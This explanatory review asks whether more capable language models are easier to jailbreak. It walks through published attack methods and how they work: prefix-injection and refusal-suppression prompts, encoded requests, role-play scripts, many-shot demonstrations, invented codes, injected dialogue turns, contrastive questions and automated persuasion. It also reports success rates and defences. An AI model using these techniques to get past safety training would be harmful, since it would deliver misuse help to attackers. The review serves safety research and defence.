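# Are smarter language models easier to misuse? Capability, long conversations and role-play jailbreaks

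## What refusal, jailbreak and susceptibility mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns it learned from a very large amount of writing. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on top of these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. The abilities these people value also carry risks. A system that writes working software can help someone write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, and some users look for ways around that training.

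Language models have grown much more capable over the past few years, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them easier or harder to misuse. Capability means how well a model does tasks in general. Researchers usually measure it by the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Capability is different from size, the number of adjustable values inside the model, although bigger models have often been more capable. Researchers disagree partly over the evidence and partly because people use "easier to misuse" to mean at least three different things.

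### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model learns from examples, in stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pretraining, developers give the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly training it to predict the next piece of text. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its "weights", the strengths of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. It produces a base model, which has a broad stock of information, some of it dangerous, but does not consistently respond helpfully. A base model that receives a question about boiling eggs may answer it, or may continue with three more questions about eggs, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

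Instruction training turns the base model into something closer to an assistant. Developers show it requests paired with good answers. They also ask people to compare its responses, and further training rewards the kind people prefer. Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe the resulting model as having three objectives that can conflict: predicting text, following instructions and staying safe.

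A refusal is a response that declines to give the harmful help the user asked for. In a mild example from Wei and colleagues, a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, declines. It does so because safety training has made a refusal the likely continuation of text that looks like a request for help with vandalism, not because of a rule written in code. Only testing can show how far this behavior extends to requests unlike the training examples.

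The word "likely" is meant literally. Chat models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can get different replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model refused all 50 harmful requests when the researchers sent each one once. When they sent each one 100 times, a second language model acting as grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A fixed rule would have produced the same refusal every time. Some of the replies were incoherent or beside the point, though, and the model is too old and too small to represent today's models.

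The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. These components can include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Classifiers and monitors that check a conversation from outside the model are called external safeguards. Because of these safeguards, testing a model alone may give different results from testing the product built on it.

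A chat model also keeps no memory of the conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software passes the model the whole conversation so far, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model generates its next reply from this text. (Products that "remember" a user from last week typically add stored notes to it.) So when the model refuses or complies, it may be responding to twenty earlier messages as well as the latest question.

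The text of a conversation can change what the model does without changing its weights. If a user lists three English words with their French translations and then adds a fourth English word alone, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is a large part of what makes these models useful. It also lets users, to some extent, teach the model new patterns during a conversation, including ones its developers would not have chosen.

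### Jailbreaks, from one message to many

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safety training taught it to refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop's chat assistant has been trained never to reveal the endings of detective novels. It refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is. The customer then asks for a reading-group quiz on the same book with an answer key, and the assistant names the murderer in one of the answers.

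Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define this formally. An attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the model's answer fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge has to look at the original because the transformed prompt may look innocent, as a request for a quiz does. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model or write the opening of its reply, because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

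The judge's task is hard because some replies neither refuse nor give the user what they asked for. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They counted a reply as unclear if, for example, the user asked about a bomb and the reply explained how to make a bath bomb. Similarly, the assistant in the bookshop might name the wrong murderer, which is not a refusal but still doesn't tell the customer how the book ends.

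In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads a jailbreak over several messages, and later messages depend on earlier replies. Many such attacks use escalation, moving step by step from harmless requests towards the harmful one. The bookshop customer could ask which characters appear in the last chapter, then which of them are still on speaking terms, then which one the police have come to see, without ever asking for the ending outright.

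Another common approach works on the model's persona, the character it is speaking as. Chat models will generally play a character when asked, so the customer might ask the bookshop's assistant to speak as the fictional detective, now retired and reminiscing about old cases. When nobody has asked for a character, training makes the model speak as a helpful and harmless one, the Assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, linked this default to a direction in a model's internal activity. It found the model's position along that direction "somewhat fragile", since deliberate prompting could push the model away from the Assistant end and some natural conversations also moved it away. Such movement during a conversation is called persona drift.

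### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set for which it obtains a harmful answer. With n requests in the test set, the formula is:

attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge counts at least one answer to request i as harmful, and 0 otherwise. If the customer tries the quiz trick on 50 novels and learns the ending of 10, the attack success rate is 20%.

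The phrase "at least one" makes the attempt budget important. This is the number of tries an attacker gets before a request counts as refused. If each try has the same chance p of working and the tries are independent, the chance of succeeding within K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 1%, and at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time, although the attack itself has not improved. Real attackers may do better than the formula suggests because they can learn from each failure, or worse because some requests fail in every variation.

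Modern jailbreak tests often automate both the attack and the grading. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used one language model as the attacker and another as the target. The attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and feedback on how close it came, and writes a better prompt, for up to 25 attempts per request. A judge that takes no part in the attack then grades all the replies. The researchers tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target this way, which would be very hard with human testers.

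An attack success rate on its own leaves a lot unsaid. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue that a safety test needs at least six elements before anyone can interpret it:

- which behaviours count as harmful
- what access the attacker has, for example to the conversation history or to the model's weights
- the attempt budget and the rule for stopping
- the judge, and how it scores partial answers
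- what the defences cost ordinary users, including refusals of harmless requests
- the exact version of the model and its settings

Published studies fill in these details so differently that their rates are often not comparable.

### Three meanings of "more susceptible"

"More susceptible to misuse" may mean that one model complies more often than another. Research papers most often use the phrase in this sense, and an attack success rate measures it.

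They may instead mean that more kinds of attack work on it. A bookshop assistant that reads forty languages can be attacked in any of them, including those an English-only assistant would not understand. A model can be more susceptible than another in one sense but not in the other. When Wei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, attacks that hid the request in a code sometimes worked on GPT-4 but hardly ever on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not decode them. Yet some role-play attacks succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

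"Easier to misuse" can also mean that the model's answers are more useful to an attacker when it does comply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scoring method that measures this. A model provides useful harmful information only if it is both willing and able to, so a refusal scores zero and any other reply scores the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A vague or garbled reply can therefore score as low as a refusal. A more capable model should give more useful answers, but a jailbreak can itself make the answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax.

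An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of meaning. Model A complies with 20% of attacks, and its answers are 30% as useful as an expert's. Model B is more capable and better defended. It complies with only 10% of attacks, but its answers are 80% as useful as an expert's. The average value of one attack is the compliance rate times the usefulness:

- Model A: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06
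- Model B: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

Model B refuses more often than Model A but is still worth a third more to an attacker. Model B's developer would have to cut its compliance from 10% to 7.5% to bring its value down to Model A's.

Repeated attempts widen the difference between the models. Suppose the attacker gets ten independent tries at each request and stops at the first success. The formula above gives a chance of compliance within ten tries of about 89% for Model A and 65% for Model B. Multiplying these by the usefulness of each model's answers gives about 0.27 for Model A and 0.52 for Model B. With no limit on tries, both models eventually comply, and they differ only in the quality of their answers.

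The multiplication is crude because it counts an answer that is 30% as useful as an expert's as 30% of the expert's help, even though that answer may be worthless in a task where one wrong step ruins the result. It also ignores what the attacker could have found with a search engine. But it is enough to show that danger can rise while the attack success rate falls.

Researchers fall roughly into three camps on how capability affects susceptibility. Wei and colleagues argue that new abilities bring new weaknesses, because safety training does not automatically extend to everything a more capable model has learned to do. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were generally harder to jailbreak, and that success depended heavily on the capability gap between the attacker and the target model. The third camp argues that safety work matters more than capability. *Scaling Trends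 in Language Model Robustness* (2024) supports this view with evidence from classification tasks, where larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training.

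## The case that capability creates new weaknesses

A trick works on a language model only if the model can follow it. If a user writes a harmful request in a cipher that the model cannot read, the user gets nothing useful back, however poor the model's safety training. A more capable model may read the cipher and answer. Each new kind of input that a model can handle therefore gives users another way to make a harmful request, and the model's developers may never have trained it to refuse requests in that form.

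It helps to split the chance of a harmful answer into two parts:

chance of a harmful answer = chance that the model understands the request × chance that it complies once it understands

More capable models are more likely to understand a jailbreak trick. People who think capability creates new weaknesses argue that the chance of a model complying once it understands does not fall fast enough to cancel this increase. But models can't understand a trick more than 100% of the time, so once they always understand it, further capability stops making that trick more effective. For the danger to keep growing, attackers must keep finding tricks that only newer models can follow.

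### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues made this argument in 2023 with two explanations of why jailbreaks work, one of which they called competing objectives. An attacker can write a prompt in which staying safe would mean doing badly at the model's other two objectives, predicting text and following instructions. In one such attack, the user tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. The model does so because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In the text the model learned from, people who begin that way hardly ever go on to refuse, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

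The researchers checked this by changing a few words in two attacks on GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The exact words mattered, as the explanation predicts. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests with the agreeable opening, and to 6% with a plain greeting in its place. The other attack gave the model rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and it worked on 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, the attack never worked.

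Wei and colleagues doubt that a bigger model would escape the conflict. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, that training tries to maximise this quantity:

reward for answers that people prefer − penalty for moving away from the base model + credit for predicting ordinary text well

The last two terms stop the model from losing its fluency and knowledge, but they also work against safety whenever a refusal would be unlikely text. Making the model larger leaves all three terms in place, so there is good reason to expect the conflict to persist. It need not get worse, though, because a larger model might be better able to satisfy all three terms at once.

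The other explanation, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, does give a reason to expect more capable models to be easier to misuse. Pretraining covers much more text, and more kinds of text, than safety training does. A model can therefore learn an ability in pretraining, and follow instructions that use it, without having seen a refusal in that setting. Suppose the bookshop's developers trained their assistant, in English, to keep the endings of detective novels secret. A later version learns to read shorthand in pretraining. Nobody has shown it a refusal in shorthand, so a customer who asks in shorthand for the murderer's name may get it.

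Attackers can also combine abilities, so Wei and colleagues expect the problem to grow quickly. If a model has 10 unusual abilities that an attacker could use, there are 45 ways to pair them, and with 20 there are 190. Developers cannot write training examples for every pair, so they depend on safety training to carry over to pairs it didn't cover.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that learns to refuse requests in English will also refuse them in every other form it understands. If it will, new abilities bring no new weaknesses. Developers had reported that safety training carried over from one language to another, but Wei and colleagues took the success of encoded requests as a warning that this carry-over may have limits.

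### What worked on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo

To test their explanations, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompt designs, including the plain request, on GPT-4 and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer.

| Attack | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (request sent as it is) | 3% | 3% |
| Request in an encoding | 34% | 3% |
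| Sensitive words in disguise | 34% | 9% |
| Strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 3% |
| Four role-play scripts popular online | 0% to 75% | 66% to 97% |
| Any attack on the list | 100% | 100% |

The strongest combination worked on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on one with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model gave unclear replies to 97% of these prompts rather than refusing them. It also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature asked with the same technique, which GPT-4 answered correctly. This is the best evidence in the study that a lack of ability can protect a model.

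By contrast, all four role-play scripts worked more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. One worked on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none to GPT-4. Both models could understand a role-play script, so GPT-4's greater ability gave the attacker little extra help. GPT-4 also had more safety training, and OpenAI reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did.

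A third model in the study, Anthropic's Claude v1.3, had apparently learned from targeted training to refuse harmful role-play. Three of the four scripts failed on every request, and the fourth worked on 9%. But the combined attacks still worked on 66% to 84% of requests. Training against one familiar trick had left the model open to less familiar ones, as mismatched generalization predicts.

The overall results for the two OpenAI models are weak evidence of which was more susceptible, because they depend on which designs the researchers tested. GPT-4 had the higher rate on 17 of the 30 designs, GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, and they tied on three. A simple average gives about 31% for GPT-4 and 26% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the list held many variations on encoding and only a few role-play scripts, and the opposite balance would have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look worse.

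An attacker who could try every attack on the list succeeded with every request on both models. In this comparison, greater capability changed which attacks worked but not whether a persistent attacker would succeed. The study supports the claim that capability opens new routes for attack much more strongly than the claim that a more capable model is easier to jailbreak overall.

### Learning from hundreds of demonstrations

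A model's knowledge of an encoding comes from pretraining. In-context learning is a more general ability that lets an attacker teach the model something new within the prompt.

During 2023, the amount of text a leading model could take in at once grew from about the length of a long essay to that of several novels. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that this extra room created a new weakness. They filled the prompt with a made-up dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. Many models continued the pattern and answered it.

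With five demonstrations, the attack did not work at all on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but with 256 it worked consistently. On a test that used yes-or-no questions to look for malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough for the attack to work on all five models the researchers tried, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The demonstrations did not have to cover the same subject as the final question as long as they were varied, but the attack failed when they all came from one unrelated subject.

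The researchers found that the effect followed a power law, a regular curve that they could write as a formula:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n demonstrations, and E means the average over many requests. The left-hand side is 0 when the model is certain to give the harmful reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. On the right, C sets the starting level, α (alpha) sets how fast the model learns from the demonstrations, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as demonstrations are added. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with C setting its height and α its slope.

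In an invented example, K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5. With 16 demonstrations, the right-hand side of the formula is 8 ÷ √16 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. With 64 demonstrations, it falls to 1 and the probability rises to about 37%. A model that learns faster, with α at 0.7 and the same K and C, reaches 37% after about 20 demonstrations instead of 64.

Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained in broadly the same way. The larger models usually learned faster, with a higher α, and so needed fewer demonstrations. Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions from examples, also followed power laws. If the mechanism is the same, a developer who weakens it to stop the attack may also weaken the model's ability to learn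 from harmless examples, which users value.

The researchers then measured how further training changed the curve. Ordinary safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. Training aimed at the attack itself, in which the model saw prompts with up to ten demonstrations and learned to give harmless replies, had the same effect. The model started out safer, but it still learned from each extra demonstration as quickly as before.

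In the invented example, suppose safety training doubles C from 8 to 16. The slower learner then needs 256 demonstrations to reach 37%, four times as many as before, while the faster learner needs about 53, less than three times as many. The same increase in C therefore protects the faster learner less. A developer could raise C until the attack no longer fits in the prompt, but a longer prompt limit would offset some of that protection. A second jailbreak used alongside the demonstrations would also offset some of it, because Anil and colleagues found that this could reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

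A much simpler defence, a warning about jailbreaks placed before and after the incoming text, did better. On requests involving deception, it cut the success rate of a prompt with 205 demonstrations from 61% to 2%. Adding demonstrations of refusals instead only cut it to 54%. The researchers did not measure how the warning would affect ordinary users, for example by causing refusals of harmless requests. Still, the result shows that an attack that depends on a model's abilities can have a simple remedy.

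The basic attack also required access through a programming interface, where a user can supply earlier turns of a conversation. Products such as ChatGPT did not allow this. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that an ordinary chat window offers less protection than it seems to. They found ways to make a model treat invented earlier turns as real. Given ten tries at each request, their attacks succeeded on 89% of a standard test set with the small Llama 3.1 8B and on 82% with GPT-4o, a far more capable model. The smaller model was no safer in this test, though two models from different companies cannot establish a trend.

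### Can training flatten the curve?

Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a different kind of training would work better, and Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, report one that did. (Panickssery worked on both papers.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a suitable refusal and ordinary chats. They also tested removing the markers that identify who is speaking, so that an attacker has to imitate them.

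The training substantially flattened the slope, and on some test sets removed it. Before this training, the model replied appropriately to the longest attacks between 3% and 79% of the time, depending on the test set. Afterwards, it did so at least 96% of the time on all four sets. Ackerman and Panickssery think their method succeeded where the earlier one failed because their training examples included attacks with many different imitation markers.

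The model kept its ability to learn from examples. It did as well as before on a harmless task that required working out a labelling rule from the prompt alone. It also became less likely to refuse innocent requests that sounded dangerous. Two AI judges comparing replies side by side did prefer the original model's style in ordinary conversation. But the researchers could not have removed so much of the weakness while keeping in-context learning if the two were inseparable.

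The evidence comes from a single small model and from attacks with no more than 48 demonstrations, whereas Anil and colleagues used hundreds on larger models. On one of the four test sets, the trained model was still learning slowly from the demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 demonstrations, which would require a prompt about four times longer than their model could take. They also suspect that the model resisted some attacks because it could not interpret the imitation markers. A stronger model might interpret them, so developers of stronger models, who most need this defence, cannot assume it will work equally well for them.

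### Conversing in an invented code

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) describes an attack that combines encoding with in-context learning. The attacker teaches the model an invented code through examples in the prompt, then has it converse in that code. Because an attacker can invent a new code for every attempt, developers cannot block the attack by training against a list of known codes.

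Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the code to see where each model failed. They looked closely at two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. When the code was close to plain English, the models refused the harmful requests. When it was very hard, they produced gibberish or unhelpful replies. The attack worked best at intermediate difficulty, where a model could follow the code but often did not refuse. Stronger models could learn harder codes, so a code too hard for a weak model could get a harmful answer from a strong one.

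This much fits the two-part formula well. It is less clear whether the attack also succeeds more often on stronger models. The researchers tried codes of many difficulties on 35 requests, with six attempts at each, and the most capable model in each family had the highest peak success rate. They concluded that the attack gets stronger with scale. But results were mixed in their main test, which used 320 requests from the public test set HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates from that test, along with those of some older attacks.

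| Attack | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 82.1% | 78.1% | 86.3% | 64.1% | 59.1% |
| Any of 11 known encoding attacks | 39.7% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| Automated persuasion, first method | 14.3% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Automated persuasion, second method | 18.1% | 14.7% | 10.3% | 30.3% | 34.4% |

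With the invented code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate. But Claude 3 Opus had a lower rate than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-4o mini. The attempt budgets also differed, at 20 for each Claude model and 36 or 40 for the GPT models. To save money, Huang and colleagues ran their widest searches for good settings only on the cheaper models, so they may have underestimated the rates for the expensive ones. Even allowing for that, the rates in the main test do not rise steadily with capability.

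In the row for known encodings, success against the Claude models fell by almost half from Haiku to 3.5 Sonnet. It should have risen if only the ability to read codes mattered. Anthropic's training may by then have addressed the familiar encodings but not new ones. Success rose against the GPT models, though, so the decline isn't a general rule.

### Overload or unfamiliarity?

Huang and colleagues propose that computational overload, rather than mismatched generalization, explains their results. Under this attack a model has to translate the request, work out an answer, put the answer back into code and notice that the request is harmful, all at once. They suggest that the translation uses so much of the model's limited computation that the safety check suffers. They support this with the finding that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell steadily as the code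 got harder, so the code was damaging the model's other work too.

According to the mismatched generalization account, the model fails to refuse because its training data didn't teach it to refuse in this code, however much computation it has available. The evidence so far fits both accounts. A simpler code takes less computation to process, but it also looks more like the plain English used in safety training, so both accounts predict that refusals will return as the code gets simpler.

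Two of Wei and colleagues' results could reflect either a gap in safety training or an overloaded model. When requests were written in one standard encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them if its replies were also encoded, but to only 9% if it could reply normally. Writing encoded replies is unfamiliar, and it is also extra work. In the other test, the harmful request was in plain English among unrelated harmless tasks. GPT-4 answered 44% of these requests, against 3% of the same requests sent alone. Wei and colleagues saw this as another gap in what safety training had covered, but the unrelated tasks might equally have overloaded the model.

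The two accounts suggest different remedies. If unfamiliarity is the problem, a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests written in many invented codes and hope that this carries over to new ones. Separating the tasks would help more if the model is overloaded. For instance, it could translate a request into plain English before deciding whether to answer.

They also lead to different forecasts. On the overload account, a stronger model should cope better with any particular code and start refusing again, so attackers would have to move on to harder codes. Huang and colleagues expect attackers to manage this. Their hardest codes were too difficult even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they suggest that future models will learn codes like these and become vulnerable to them. They are extrapolating from models released in 2024 and assuming that the ability to learn a code will keep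 growing faster than the ability to recognise harm within it, which their experiments could not test.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, or between Claude and GPT-4o, don't separate the effects of capability from the effects of how companies train their models. A fairer test compares a small and a large model from the same family. These often share much of their training, although size is rarely their only difference.

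In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) used contrastive questions to compare smaller and larger models in five families (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT models). In this attack, the attacker asks about something legitimate and gets the model to explain it by contrast with its harmful opposite. The researchers tested the models on three sets of 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if both GPT-4 and a human judge agreed that it was.

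The attack succeeded more often on the larger models, by about 12 percentage points on average on one set of requests, 8 on another and 10 on the third. Sachdeva and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply the harmful half of a contrast. Each set has 50 requests, so the average increase is four to six harmful answers per set. That is a small difference for any one pair of models, and the result is persuasive mainly because it recurs across several developers' models. The OpenAI pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, is the least useful of the five because its models come from different generations.

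In a second comparison, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) sent encoded requests to the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 (the numbers are billions of adjustable values). They began with a harmless encoded question about the capital of France. The smallest model kept repeating a stock greeting, the middle one answered "Paris", and the largest answered in a full sentence. The researchers then sent 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, both in plain English and encoded. Safety on the encoded requests declined as the models got larger.

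Goldstein and colleagues developed their attack independently of Huang and colleagues, so the two studies support each other to some extent. Both found that larger models could follow codes that defeated smaller ones. But the smallest Llama model is a weak baseline for safety, because much of its apparent safety came from not understanding the question, and it would be no use to an honest customer who needed the same ability. Comparing the 70B and 405B models is more informative about safety training, since both could answer in code.

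To fix this, Goldstein and colleagues propose making a model write out the decoded text of every encoded message, even if the user has told it not to. The model would then be responding to a request in plain English, the form its safety training covers best.

### Does persuasion work better on stronger models?

Persuasion is closer to what an ordinary user might try than codes or long lists of demonstrations. The user offers reasons why the model should help, or invents a situation in which helping seems acceptable. In theory, capability could matter here too, because an argument can only sway a model that understands it. But a model that understands an argument well may also detect its flaws.

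Huang and colleagues' results give a rough check on whether capability affects persuasion. They compared their code with two older methods (the last two rows of their results above) in which one language model writes an appeal, reads the target's reply and tries again. Both methods worked slightly better on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, by 2.5 and 4.1 points. On the Claude models, their success rates fell as capability rose, from 14.3% to 9.7% and from 18.1% to 10.3%. The pattern depends on the developer, so these results show no general effect of capability on persuasion.

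Unlike the coded tests, these tests are limited because their results depend on how persuasive the attacking model is, as well as on the target. A weak persuader may fail against a strong model when a better persuader would have succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues have directly studied this gap between attacker and target.

The model's version made a larger difference than its size. Other researchers had reported a 94% success rate for the second persuasion method on an early release of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues got 34% with a version from August 2024, which they describe as having stronger safety tuning. The tests may have differed in other ways, but there is no reason to think GPT-4o became much less capable between the two versions.

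### Old attacks fade and new ones appear

The same thing happens between generations of models. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, but the second is newer and more capable. Meng and colleagues found that two established jailbreaks had success rates 67% and 99% lower on the newer model. Sachdeva and colleagues saw a similar fall with an older attack built on nested fictional scenes. Its average success rate across their three test sets was about 27% on Llama 2 7B and 7% on Llama 3.1 8B.

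Their own contrastive questions, however, worked better on the newer model, with the average success rate rising from about 37% to 67%. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's stronger reasoning, which it needs to infer the request from the contrast. A safety test would therefore have shown a clear improvement between the two models if it used only the older attacks, but a clear decline if it used only contrastive questions.

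The most defensible version of the case is probably that greater capability keeps creating new weaknesses for developers to find and fix, not that it makes a model steadily weaker against everything. When developers learn about an attack, they train against it and its success rate falls. Meanwhile, their models gain abilities that nobody has yet tried to exploit, and some of these turn out to be exploitable.

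Some of these weaknesses can be fixed quickly. Sachdeva and colleagues also tested two defences that instruct the model to reason about a request before answering. In one, the model breaks the request into parts and works out what the user intends, and in the other it considers what harm its answer could lead to. Across five models, these defences cut the success of contrastive questions by about 93% and 95%. With the first defence, GPT-4o went from giving harmful answers to 58% to 86% of requests, depending on the test set, to giving none. Phi-3 mini, a much smaller model, still gave harmful answers to between 8% and 16%. The defences rely on the same reasoning ability that the researchers had blamed for the weakness.

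All these comparisons between weaker and stronger models involve models released in 2023 and 2024. Some of the findings have been partly replicated. Ackerman and Panickssery found the many-shot power law again in Llama 3.1 8B, and Goldstein and colleagues' results on codes resemble those of Huang and colleagues. But the models are old by the standards of the field, and their developers have had time to train newer ones against every attack described. To find out whether capability still creates weaknesses at the same rate, researchers would have to test current models with attacks that use abilities the older ones lacked, because rerunning the old attacks would mostly measure how well developers had patched them.

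## The case that capable models are harder to jailbreak

A more capable model can follow more tricks, but it may also recognize more of them. If a customer asks the bookshop's assistant for a quiz with an answer key, a weaker model may treat this as an ordinary quiz request. A stronger one may work out that the key would give away the ending, and leave out the question about it.

Almost any modern chat model understands a request in ordinary language. For attacks that rely on persuasion or a cover story, the chance that the model understands is already close to 100%, so further capability can only change the other part of the two-part formula, the chance that it complies once it understands. People who think capable models are harder to jailbreak expect that chance to fall, because a better model more accurately identifies what the user wants and which rule applies.

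A more capable model should also apply its rules more consistently, and small gains in consistency matter a lot when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose one model wrongly complies with one in 20 rewordings of a harmful request, and another with one in 200. An attacker with 25 independent tries would succeed about 72% of the time against the first model and about 12% against the second.

Capability alone is not enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's safety rules to the law and the model to a judge. A good judge is little use if nobody has written the law, or if the judge doesn't know it. The model must also be able to distinguish between parts of its input, such as its developer's instructions and text from a website. A better judge is more skilled at applying a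 known rule to an unfamiliar case. The strongest form of the argument is therefore that, once safety training has taught models clear rules, more capable models will apply them to harmful requests in more disguises.

Some results from 2023 and 2024 fit the view that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. GPT-4 resisted popular role-play scripts better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and a reasoning defence tested by Sachdeva and colleagues protected GPT-4o better than the much smaller Phi-3 mini. As *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* notes, Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models better resisted human testers' attempts to break them, but they studied only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend.

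### Models that attack other models

None of these comparisons accounts for the attacker's skill, so a low attack success rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Panfilov and colleagues designed their study to separate these explanations.

The study used language models in place of human red-teamers, the people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers can't easily make a human tester more or less capable, but they can replace one attacking model with another and keep everything else the same. The study covered 29 target models from different families, with attackers both weaker and stronger than their targets.

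The attackers used four methods that imitate how people jailbreak models, including one multi-turn attack. Each attacker worked on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. Against each target, it had up to 25 tries per request with each method. These attacks rely on persuading the target, so the results provide little evidence about encoding attacks, which depend more on the target's ability to read the message.

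More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's success rate rose roughly in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge. The correlation was above 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight line, so the scores predicted most of the difference between good and bad attackers. The pattern appeared even though the models had no special training in jailbreaking.

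Scores on the social-science questions predicted attacking skill best. This may be because jailbreaking in ordinary language is mostly persuasion, and knowing how people respond to arguments and social pressure might also help against a model trained on human writing. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But the finding is only a correlation, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so the social-science scores may partly reflect a broader skill that the study didn't measure.

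The third main result is that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A weak model could often jailbreak a target at its own level but struggled against a much more capable one.

### The capability gap as a formula

Panfilov and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula that predicts the attack success rate from the capability gap. They measure capability by MMLU-Pro scores, but subtracting one score from another would understate differences near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth.

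The logit is a standard way to correct for this. It starts from the odds, the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, and takes the natural logarithm:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A score of 80% has odds of 4 and a logit of about 1.39, and a score of 90% has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.20. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' logits:

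gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero when the models are equally capable, positive when the attacker is stronger and negative when the target is. Attack success rates also run from 0% to 100%, so the formula uses their logit too:

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

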